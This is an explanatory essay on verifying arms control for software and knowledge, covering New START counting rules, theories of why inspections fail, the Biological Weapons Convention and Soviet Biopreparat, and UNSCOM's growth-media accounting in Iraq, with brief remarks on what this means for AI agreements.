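# Arms control for knowledge and software: the record and what it means for AI agreements

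## Why are knowledge and software harder to control than weapons that can be counted?

In arms control, states negotiate limits on the weapons they possess or use. Most of these limits apply to objects, such as warships, missiles and warheads. A smaller body of rules covers things that people can copy: biological know-how, encryption, hacking tools, digital weapon designs and, since 2025, the weights of AI models (files of numbers, learned in training, that make a model work). Nearly all of these are dual use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications, but missiles and warships have civilian counterparts too. The larger difference is in verification, the process by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

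### Bans, limits and export controls

A treaty ban forbids a class of weapon. Examples are the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A numerical limit permits the weapon but caps the number. An export control is a national rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or provide them to foreigners. Supplier states often coordinate their licensing, as the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have done since 1987.

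Bans and limits bind the states that might hold the weapon, while export control regimes bind the states that might supply it, to keep it from a country outside the agreement. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, points out that the seller, not the buyer, breaks such an agreement, because its members are the ones giving up sales or the chance to arm an ally.

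A ban is also harder to verify than a limit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives the example of a state with advanced nuclear skills. A few hidden warheads would change little if a treaty allowed the state a hundred, but they could transform the balance of power if it allowed none, so other states need to watch much more closely under a ban.

### How a missile limit works

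New START, the treaty that governed American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from February 2011 to February 2026, shows how states verify a numerical limit. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists three ceilings, which both sides had seven years to meet. The table compares these with the first totals the two governments declared, taken from the Air & Space Forces Association's *START Counting*.

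| | Ceiling from February 2018 | United States, February 2011 | Russia, February 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

The United States therefore had to shed 250 deployed warheads, while Russia started out under two of the three ceilings.

These totals depend on counting rules. For a missile, the parties counted the re-entry vehicles on it, which are shells that each protect one warhead. They counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so an inspector would have found nothing to count. The bomber rule was arbitrary, but both sides could apply it and get the same answer.

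Next, each government gave the other a database declaring the numbers, types and locations of its forces and the number of warheads on each deployed missile. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. By some point in 2012 the two sides had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

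Each side could make 18 inspection visits a year to check the other's declarations, and in 2011 both used all 18. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile at short notice. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them. If the database listed three warheads on that missile and the inspectors counted four covered shapes, the declaration was false. Since the hosts could not know which missile the inspectors would choose, they risked being caught with every extra warhead they hid.

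### What changes when the thing is a file

All of this depends on three facts about missiles that aren't true of files: a missile is in one place at a time, someone has to build it in a factory, and it is gone once a crew has cut it up.

Copying a program or a design costs almost nothing. Vaynman and Volpe note that once an advanced hacking tool is discovered, attackers and defenders around the world can sometimes modify and reuse its code. Limiting the number of copies therefore achieves little, because a state with one copy of a design is about as well off as a state with a thousand. The remaining options are a ban, which needs the closest monitoring, and a control on who may receive the file.

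Copying a design also leaves the original in place. An inventory would show that a warhead had been stolen, but not that a design had been copied, so the owner may never learn of the theft. Serial numbers don't help, because a thief can copy the number along with the file or remove it.

A state also cannot prove that it has destroyed every copy of a file, even if it has. Inspectors can watch a technician crush a disk, as they can watch a crew cut up a missile, but that doesn't show whether other copies exist. To rule those out, they would have to search every storage device in the country and every device abroad that its officials could reach.

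Possessing software or knowledge also leaves little trace. Missiles need silos, crews and transporters, which satellites can photograph. A file can sit on an ordinary office drive until someone uses it, and by then a ban on possession has already failed. Similarly, export officers can hold a crate at a port, but an intangible transfer (the export of software or knowledge by electronic means, speech or teaching) does not go through customs.

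Guards and access controls may still keep a file secret while only a few people hold it. But a government can guard its own secret much more easily than it can convince a rival that a file does not exist.

It also matters what kind of thing the file contains, and what else a user needs. Discussions of "controlling knowledge" tend to run four things together:

- Written knowledge covers papers, blueprints, recipes and gene sequences. It copies perfectly, but a person has to understand it and act on it.
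- Software copies just as easily, and a machine carries out the instructions, so a user can get the result without understanding how the author produced it. AI model weights belong here.
- Practical skill, or tacit knowledge, comes from practice and contact with practitioners. Nobody can email it, and it can be a barrier even to someone who has the full instructions.
- Physical inputs are the materials and machines that turn the rest into a weapon: fissile material, growth media for bacteria, computer chips. People cannot copy them, and inspectors can count them.

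Nuclear controls succeeded, to the extent that they did, by concentrating on the inputs. A 1963 US intelligence estimate, quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, already called the plutonium route to a bomb "a well-marked trail". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 put inspectors into the plants that handle fissile material and did not try to suppress knowledge of that route. Skill is also hard to control. Coe and Vaynman observe that Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological programmes ended after the 1991 Gulf War, but the country kept the people who could restart them.

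Physical inputs can be counted, but their purpose is not always clear. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to decide which machines in about 7,000 German factories were for making arms. Many could make either arms or civilian goods, and one firm disguised its artillery production as railway work. The inspectors responded with repeated, unannounced visits, which Germany could not refuse because it had lost the war.

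### Seeing enough without seeing too much

States that have not lost a war can refuse inspections, and often do. Coe and Vaynman use the reasons for these refusals to explain why arms control is rare. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who agreed to arm less could in principle keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can remove the fear by letting the other side inspect. They argue that access sufficient to detect cheating may also expose the state's vulnerabilities.

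In their model, state A watches and state B may arm. In each period B can pay a cost k for a probability λ of acquiring new arms. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. A deal saves the two sides the cost of arming and conflict, and this saving, S, is the most that A can offer B for keeping its word. Write G for what B gains from new arms compared with the treatment it gets if A catches it, and δ for the weight B gives to the next period relative to the present one. A deal without inspections can hold only if

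δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. For a given temptation, the inequality sets a minimum value of τ, the least that A must be able to see. If spies and satellites can reveal that much on their own, the states can sign a deal without inspections.

If they cannot, B has to open up, and a similar condition applies with the higher detection rate that openness brings. But openness also improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race, and above some ceiling A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. Agreement is possible only when the floor lies below the ceiling. In the special case where inspectors learn only whether B is complying, there is no ceiling, and in the model the two sides always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to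 cheat.

Software weapons require closer monitoring than weapons that can be counted. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar impact, because a warship is large and looks unlike a merchant vessel. A state that keeps a hidden copy of the software can also rearm almost at once, and the faster a state can arm, the more closely others must watch it. Their model also assumes that a newly armed state reveals its new power in order to bargain with it. That is plausible for a nuclear weapon but fits a hacking tool badly, because a target that learns of the tool can repair the flaw it exploits. Without that assumption, a rival can punish only the arming it detects.

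The historical evidence is strongest on states' motives. Between the world wars the great powers limited their large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies and journalists could see them. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies, where civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be switched to military use and only inspections could have shown whether countries were complying. British officials opposed inspections because inspectors would have discovered how small Britain's stocks were; the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

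In Iraq the same fear contributed to a war. The government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors' visits to presidential palaces and to the security office that both concealed weapons work and protected Saddam Hussein. The fear had a basis, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

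In the INF Treaty talks, American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled for narrower access, with a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

It is less clear how often this trade-off prevents agreement. Coe and Vaynman chose their three settings for variety. They find that these arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not the share that a better inspection scheme would have prevented.

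### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe then surveyed the whole range of modern weapons instead of a few chosen cases. They listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves since the industrial revolution, and scored each one high or low on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. They judge it from the technology's physical properties, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely a technology is used across an economy and its armed forces, and so how much an inspector might learn beyond what the inspection is meant to check. They judge it from the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, low distinguishability raises the floor and high integration lowers the ceiling.

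Some of the 24 technologies changed position over time, so there are 29 cases. Arms control is easiest when distinguishability is high and integration is low, but only two cases fit that description. One is the long-range missile after 1970. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections as part of a proposed missile freeze in 1964. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in silos while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the first strategic arms limits followed. Coe and Vaynman credit this success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the visible differences between the missiles and the space rockets, citing a 1971 intelligence estimate that discusses them at length.

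Nuclear technology has low distinguishability and low integration. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so verification needs inspectors on site. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy, so the inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried about industrial espionage in their nuclear plants but raised no wider military objection. Agreements exist for about half of the six cases with this combination, and they are usually narrow in scope or backed by inspections.

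The largest group, with sixteen cases, has high distinguishability and high integration, and it includes warships. Heavy guns and armour make warships easy to identify, so states can limit them without letting foreigners into their shipyards. Where governments needed inspections, as for the tanks and aircraft covered by the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, they restricted when and where inspectors could go.

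When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both sectors rely on it heavily, it falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". A deal then needs intrusive inspections, which would reveal more than states can safely disclose. Vaynman and Volpe's most detailed example is the anti-satellite weapon. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and many industries depended on satellites. The superpowers held three rounds of negotiations on limits between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the information disclosed in inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

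Biotechnology is in the dead zone from 1953 on. Vaynman and Volpe score its distinguishability as low throughout, because weapons programmes, vaccine research and drug companies use the same microbes and much of the same equipment. They raise its civilian integration from low to high in 1953, when DNA's structure was discovered, although most of the commercial growth came after the first genetic engineering techniques of 1973. Its military integration stays low, which makes it a mixed case. Chemical technology has the same scores, yet they place it with nuclear technology among the more tractable cases. Their reason is that chemical companies accepted inspections and biotechnology companies fought them. That may well be historically accurate, but industry's attitude during the negotiations is close to the outcome the theory is supposed to predict. They rate the biological case as only moderate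 support for the theory, partly because states did sign a convention, though it had no means of verification.

Cyber weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian tools, and the technology is highly integrated into both military and civilian life. A bank's security team and a foreign intelligence service may run the same network scanner, and spyware companies sell to commercial as well as military customers. Vaynman and Volpe count the absence of any treaty as strong support for their theory, but they cite less negotiating history for cyber weapons than for satellites. American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban in 1996, Russia then proposed cyber disarmament treaties at the United Nations several times, and the United States opposed them. That account doesn't show any government rejecting a ban because inspectors would see too much. The United States may instead have opposed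 the treaties because it expected to stay ahead.

AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to meet "insurmountable challenges". Rivals would have to examine a system's code closely to tell whether it was for military use, and states would not let them, because the same technology is used throughout their armed forces and industries. Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour instead. Other states can check compliance with such rules by observing effects, but they can respond only after the damage has occurred.

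An agreement might not have to separate military AI from civilian AI, though the forecast assumes it would. Coe and Vaynman remark in passing that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that nobody would have needed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones. The harm to the civilian economy made that unattractive. A cap on all AI training would do similar economic harm and remove the same difficulty, though inspectors could still learn secrets while checking compliance. Inputs also complicate the forecast. Vaynman and Volpe exclude semiconductors and supercomputers from their dataset because these are not themselves weapons, and a quick scoring puts both in the dead zone. But chips are physical objects, which is why proposals for monitoring AI so often begin with them.

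### What the theory leaves out

The scores are judgements that Vaynman and Volpe made from histories and declassified documents. They publish their codebook and test some of their choices. For instance, moving the start of modern biotechnology from 1915 to 1917 does not change their results. Still, a scale with only "high" and "low" hides a lot of variation, and two cases give limited support to a claim about where arms control works best. They also group together agreements that work in different ways, including export control regimes and terms that victors imposed on defeated states, and they acknowledge that technology is harder to isolate as a cause in both.

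More importantly, their theory covers only the obstacles that a technology creates, holding all else equal. It leaves out governments' reasons for wanting a deal or walking away from one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three such reasons: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. It argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Vaynman has since addressed politics directly in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which argues that uncertainty from changes of leadership or social unrest can open the way to agreements between adversaries.

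New START ended for political reasons. Its missiles were as easy to count in 2023 as in 2011, but Russia suspended its participation that February, and the US found it in breach for refusing inspections, meetings and notifications (NTI, *New START Treaty*). When the treaty expired in February 2026, the two countries had no bilateral limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). President Trump wants China in any successor, which *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) describes as a collision between three sets of contradictory goals. The three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks on 19 November 2026, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

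## What did the Biological Weapons Convention ban, and how was it broken?

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, but it gave no one the right to inspect anything. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official records, enlarged its secret bioweapons programme soon after signing the treaty. Western governments took about fifteen years to learn how big that programme was.

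### Why states accepted a ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. But that agreement did not cover manufacture, stockpiling or verification, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* notes. Several governments built up arsenals without breaking it.

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then diplomats had mostly treated chemical and biological weapons as one problem, and several armies were reluctant to give up their chemical stocks. The British government acknowledged that verification, as disarmament negotiators understood the word, was not technically possible for microbes. Weapons work overlaps with vaccine work, and because microbes multiply, a state can grow a stockpile when it wants one instead of keeping one. Britain asked other governments to weigh the risk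 of cheating against the risk of having no treaty.

That November, President Nixon ended the American offensive programme and limited biological work to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins (poisons that living things produce), a step that Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits to the biologist Matthew Meselson. The United States was disarming whether or not others did, so it had little to lose from a treaty that bound everyone. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint chemical and biological ban, and by September twelve countries had agreed on a text.

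The usual military argument for giving up biological weapons was that they weren't very useful. Disease takes days to appear, the wind can carry it the wrong way, and it may spread to the attacker's own troops. A country with nuclear weapons had a surer way to threaten mass killing. In Coe and Vaynman's model, when a state would gain little from cheating (a low G), the other side doesn't need to be able to detect as much. The negotiators in effect assumed that G was small for every state.

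American officials had reason to doubt this. Secret field trials had already shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in the hands of hostile, poorer countries, and it interprets Nixon's renunciation as a misleading message that such weapons weren't worth the effort. It also points to the criticism the United States faced for using herbicides in Vietnam. The article is inferring motives, but if it is right, the argument for doing without inspectors was weaker than the American government let on.

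### The same culture, lawful and unlawful

Article I bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining microbes, other biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

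The treaty bans anything relevant to a weapon unless the holder has a permitted purpose for it and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, and the treaty uses it instead of a list of forbidden germs. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports from the treaty's meetings, calls it the concept underpinning the convention, though diplomats rarely mention it directly.

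A laboratory may lawfully keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria to test whether a new vaccine protects animals, because both the type and the quantity suit that purpose. If the defence ministry told the director to use the same strain for a weapon, the vials would become unlawful that day, even if nobody had touched them. An excessive quantity can also be evidence of an unlawful purpose. If the laboratory held enough bacteria for a thousand years of vaccine tests, its stated purpose would no longer explain the amount. But a small culture looks the same whatever its purpose, and an inspector who tested it would learn only the strain.

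Evidence of purpose therefore has to come from other sources, such as orders, budgets, the other equipment on the site, or the people who work there.

"Protective" purposes are the hardest to judge, because a defence programme has to study the threat. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had paid a contractor to build and test a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how well it worked. Officials called the project defensive. Critics replied that the treaty's exception for protective purposes covers only agents and toxins, not delivery devices.

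Article I does not mention research either. Britain's first draft would have banned research aimed at producing weapons, but the final text bans only development and the stages after it. One practical reason was that weapons scientists and doctors want to know many of the same things about a disease. But the treaty does not define where research ends and development begins, so a state can go a long way towards a weapon before it clearly breaks the rule, and another state that discovers the work may not be able to prove a violation.

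### Complaining to the Security Council

A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it under Article V, either directly or at a meeting of the members. It can also submit a complaint, with its evidence, to the UN Security Council under Article VI. All members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

But any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto an investigation, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any investigation of itself. A complainant also has to provide evidence before an investigation begins, though often only an investigation can produce it. In 1969 Britain proposed a companion resolution asking the UN Secretary-General to be ready to investigate complaints without delay, but nothing like it accompanied the final treaty. A later mechanism lets the Secretary-General investigate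 alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, but not their secret development or possession.

In October 2022, 47 years into the treaty, Russia became the first state to use Article VI. It alleged that the United States was running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. When the Council voted on an investigation that November, only China joined Russia in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Earlier that year, Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) had argued in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* that even the best investigative techniques are of little use without "a clear and accepted path" for invoking them. They recommended written procedures for both articles, which would help with muddled or minor cases but wouldn't remove the veto.

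### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before 1972. Around 1973 and 1974, after signing the treaty, its leadership added a new network of institutes and factories called Biopreparat. Officially, it was a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and medicines. It did make some, which provided cover for the buildings, the staff and the purchases of foreign equipment. Its main task was to apply the new science of genetics to weapons.

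By the late 1980s Biopreparat had more than 30,000 employees at some forty sites, according to its deputy director, Kanatzhan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek). He estimated that the whole Soviet programme, including the laboratories of the defence and agriculture ministries, employed about twice as many. Even if his figures are somewhat high, no other country is known to have built a biological weapons programme this large.

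Alibek also recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon. They assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme, as the Soviet Union had, and many of them thought they were catching up. The United States really had stopped, but it had no convincing way to show this because the treaty had no inspections. Their absence helped the Soviet Union hide its violations and also deprived the United States of some of the benefit of complying.

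### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax that had escaped into the air from Compound 19, a military biological facility in the south of the city. At least 66 people died.

Reports reached the West through Soviet émigrés within months. In March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference in Geneva, the United States asked the Soviet government for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that people had caught anthrax from eating the meat of infected animals. The lie was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region and some animals had died. KGB officers had removed the hospital records.

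The story remained credible for more than a decade. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured American institutions to present the tainted-meat account in detail, and many scientists found it convincing. Meselson, who had advised the CIA on the case in 1980, considered it plausible. American intelligence officials generally did not, but they couldn't disprove it. Their satellite photographs showed a guarded compound with features they associated with biological work, though an army vaccine laboratory might have looked much the same.

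The proof came from inside the country after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies, and in 1993 they published findings showing that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 to interview families and work out where each victim had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of Compound 19 on 2 April, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. He and his colleagues published a map of these locations in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

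Proving the leak did not by itself prove a violation, because Article I lets a laboratory hold anthrax for defensive work, and such a laboratory could also have an accident. To show a hostile purpose, someone had to explain what the compound was for.

### Two defectors and an admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, contacted the British embassy during a work trip to Paris and defected. He told British intelligence officers that Biopreparat's civilian network was a front for a weapons programme far larger than the West had suspected. Western analysts had been watching military sites and had missed a whole organisation, much of it in plain view. Pasechnik knew less about the military side and the production plants than about his own institute.

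Britain and the United States now had an excellent witness, but they complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev's government in 1990 instead of taking the case to the Security Council. This was partly because they didn't want to weaken Gorbachev while negotiating with him over German unification and nuclear arms. Soviet officials denied the charge, and visits to Soviet and American sites in 1991 settled little.

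Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. As the second most senior person in Biopreparat, he had seen the plans of the whole network and could describe how it worked with the armed forces. He said the Soviet Union relied heavily on factories it could switch to weapons production as war approached. An inspector who counted weapons in peacetime would have missed most of that capacity. Other specialists have doubted some of his later claims about particular agents, but Pasechnik and Russian officials independently supported his main account.

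Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, acknowledged the programme early in 1992 and banned further work on it that April. In May he told a Russian newspaper that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, so he was in a position to know. Russia has since retreated from these admissions, and its officials have again denied that there was an offensive programme.

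Pasechnik defected about fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded, and Yeltsin's admission came about eighteen years after the founding. Satellites had photographed many of the sites, but the images did not show what the people working there intended. National intelligence can be expected to have this weakness when distinguishability is low. Under the general purpose criterion, the violation lay mainly in the programme's purpose, which came to light only when people who had worked in the programme disclosed it.

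### Declarations that nobody checks

In 1986, with the Sverdlovsk dispute unresolved, the treaty's members agreed to exchange information every year. Each member is meant to submit a report by 15 April on its research centres and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories, relevant laws and past weapons programmes. These reports are called confidence-building measures and, according to *BWC confidence-building measures*, were meant to compensate for what the treaty lacked.

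Participation was poor for decades but has improved. Members submitted 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had submitted reports for that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit has an authorised staff of four and is the closest thing the convention has to its own organisation.

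In August 2025 the unit's head, Daniel Feakes, told members that 35 of them had never submitted a report, down from 62 in 2020 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). About 65% of that year's reports were open only to other governments, which don't seem to read them much. At a 2024 workshop for the officials who handle these reports, 29% of those polled said they never looked at other countries' submissions, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7% looked regularly. Around 60 people answered, so the percentages are rough, but one would expect these officials to be the most interested readers.

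Feakes reminded the meeting that the reports are no substitute for verification and were not designed to assess compliance. Under New START, a government that made a false declaration risked exposure at the next inspection. No inspectors check the biological reports, so a government can leave out a laboratory, or describe its work as vaccine research, without that risk. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987, when Biopreparat was near its peak, and reported no offensive programme.

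Even an honest report may be incomplete. Feakes noted that in many countries the official who writes it has no legal power to demand information from other ministries. Preparing one can still be useful. CBW Events observes that it makes a government check what is going on in its own laboratories. The reports also give analysts a baseline. A government will find it harder to explain away a site it never declared, but someone must first find the site by other means, such as a satellite photograph or a defector's account.

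### Did the ban fail?

The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop a determined great power from arming. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member, and faced almost no consequences under the treaty when the programme was exposed. South Africa, also a member, had a smaller secret programme in the 1980s. The US State Department still assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny, and the convention offers no accepted way to settle the dispute.

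Guthrie takes the opposite view in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Commentators feared for half a century that biological weapons would become widespread, and he credits the convention with a major part in the fact that they did not. Nearly every state has now joined, although Egypt and Syria have signed without ratifying and Israel has not signed.

It is hard to know how much of the credit the treaty deserves, because we can't observe the same period without it. If biological weapons were of little military use, most states would have left them alone anyway. Nuclear weapons, alliances and the fear of infecting one's own population may all have mattered more than the treaty.

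The behaviour of the violators is better evidence that the norm has some influence on states. No government today openly claims a right to biological weapons. The Soviet Union went to great expense to hide its programme, and Russia uses the treaty's terms when it accuses the United States. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, yet the Soviet Union, unlike the newly armed state in Coe and Vaynman's model, kept quiet for almost twenty years. So the norm seems to have made the weapons less useful to the Soviet Union, though it did not persuade the Soviet Union to give them up.

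The breadth of Article I has lasted better than anything else in the treaty. Genetic engineering arrived a year after states signed, and a fixed list of microbes would soon have been out of date. The general purpose criterion covered engineered organisms without any amendment. In August 2026 the chair of the current talks pointed to reports of AI being used to design viruses not seen in nature, and the criterion covers those too. Like the anthrax in the freezer, such a virus is lawful in a vaccine study but unlawful in a weapons programme. Article I is this broad because the ban depends on purpose, which is what outsiders find hardest to see. A fixed list would be easier to check, although it would also be easier to evade.

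The convention's members tried to add inspections through a protocol, but the proposal collapsed in 2001. A working group has been negotiating a new package of measures since 2023. According to CBW Events, its members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of their report's wording by the end of August 2026, with Iran and Russia raising the main objections in recent sessions. Their last scheduled session begins on 7 December 2026. They are expected to recommend, at most, another working group to discuss verification.

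## Can inspectors tell permitted biology from a weapons programme?

Diplomats argued for two decades about whether anyone could verify a ban on biological weapons. The first two serious attempts began in the early 1990s. In Iraq, inspectors with the right to go anywhere exposed a weapons programme, though it took them four years. In Russia, inspectors with much weaker rights confirmed much of what defectors had said about past weapons work, but couldn't establish whether it had stopped.

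### Growth media in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. Iraq told the inspectors that its biological work had involved only ten people and produced ten research papers.

Evidence about growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria, discredited this story. The inspectors compared the activity Iraq declared with the supplies it must have used, a method called input accounting that proposals for monitoring AI apply to chips. According to UNSCOM (1995), an Iraqi state purchasing agency imported nearly 39 tonnes of media in 1988, which Iraq said were for hospital tests. But all of Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipment would have lasted them almost two centuries,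 and the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. Hospitals buy media in packets of a kilogram or less because an opened packet soon spoils, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. It also left out the types that hospitals used most, and the types it included were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria.

The inspectors found 22 tonnes of media in storage, which left about 17 tonnes unexplained. Iraq said it had sent the missing media to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed them and all the paperwork after the war. None had gone to the Baghdad region, where there were no riots. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them. *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, by the former inspector Kraatz-Wadsack, gives slightly higher figures, with 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing, probably because they include purchases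 from 1989 and 1990.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents at Al Hakam, which it had described as an animal feed plant. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC (2005), credits the growth media evidence with forcing this admission. Iraq still denied putting any agent into weapons. On 7 August Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, according to UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Al Hakam alone had made 8,425 litres of anthrax and about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin in 1990. Accounting for growth media had exposed the production, but Iraq admitted to the weapons only after Kamel defected.

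Site visits revealed less. Inspectors first went to Al Hakam in September 1991, after Iraq had cleaned it, and their samples tested negative. They noticed the air defences, the bunkers and the poor economics of the supposed feed business. But the plant had so few barriers against escaping germs that they assumed nobody could be growing dangerous ones there. They were judging the plant by their own countries' safety standards, but Iraq had accepted more risk. By April 1995 UNSCOM was citing a different safety feature, the expensive air filters on the animal house, as a sign of work with infectious material.

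The inspectors also visited a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah several times and judged it legitimate. It was a real vaccine plant, built by a foreign company, but Iraq had also made a biological agent there. UNMOVIC concludes that converting a legitimate plant in this way is hard to detect if the conversion is brief and needs only minor adjustments.

From April 1995 until 1998, UNSCOM also monitored Iraq's civilian biology. Its list of 79 sites included 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, and the monitoring team made more than 150 visits in about six months. Kraatz-Wadsack considers the monitoring a success because nobody has found evidence of prohibited biological work during that period. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, largely agreed. In *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), it reported no sign of a military biological programme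 after 1996. It thought this was because Iraq wanted relief from sanctions and feared the embarrassment of discovery, a fear that the inspectors presumably helped to create. But the group also found that Iraq's security services had run laboratories around Baghdad that UN inspectors never knew about, though it had no evidence that these made weapons for the army.

### What the missing tonnes could not show

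Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991. It had destroyed them without UN witnesses and had removed the records, so inspectors could not reconcile what Iraq had made with what it had destroyed, even when Iraq was telling the truth. UNSCOM (1999) told the Security Council that it had "no firm basis for either side" of a biological balance sheet.

In early 2003 the White House used the remaining uncertainty in its case against Iraq. It said that 2,160 kilograms of unexplained growth media was enough to produce 26,000 litres of anthrax, three times what Iraq had declared. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had apparently destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992, and probably its remaining bulk agent, although the group could not fully document this.

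In 1995 a gap in Iraq's accounts of its growth media pointed to a real weapons programme. In 2003 a smaller gap was part of the argument for a war over weapons stocks that almost certainly no longer existed. Missing growth media can show that someone probably grew something, but not that the product still exists. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says that proving a negative is often a "mission impossible" for the inspected country.

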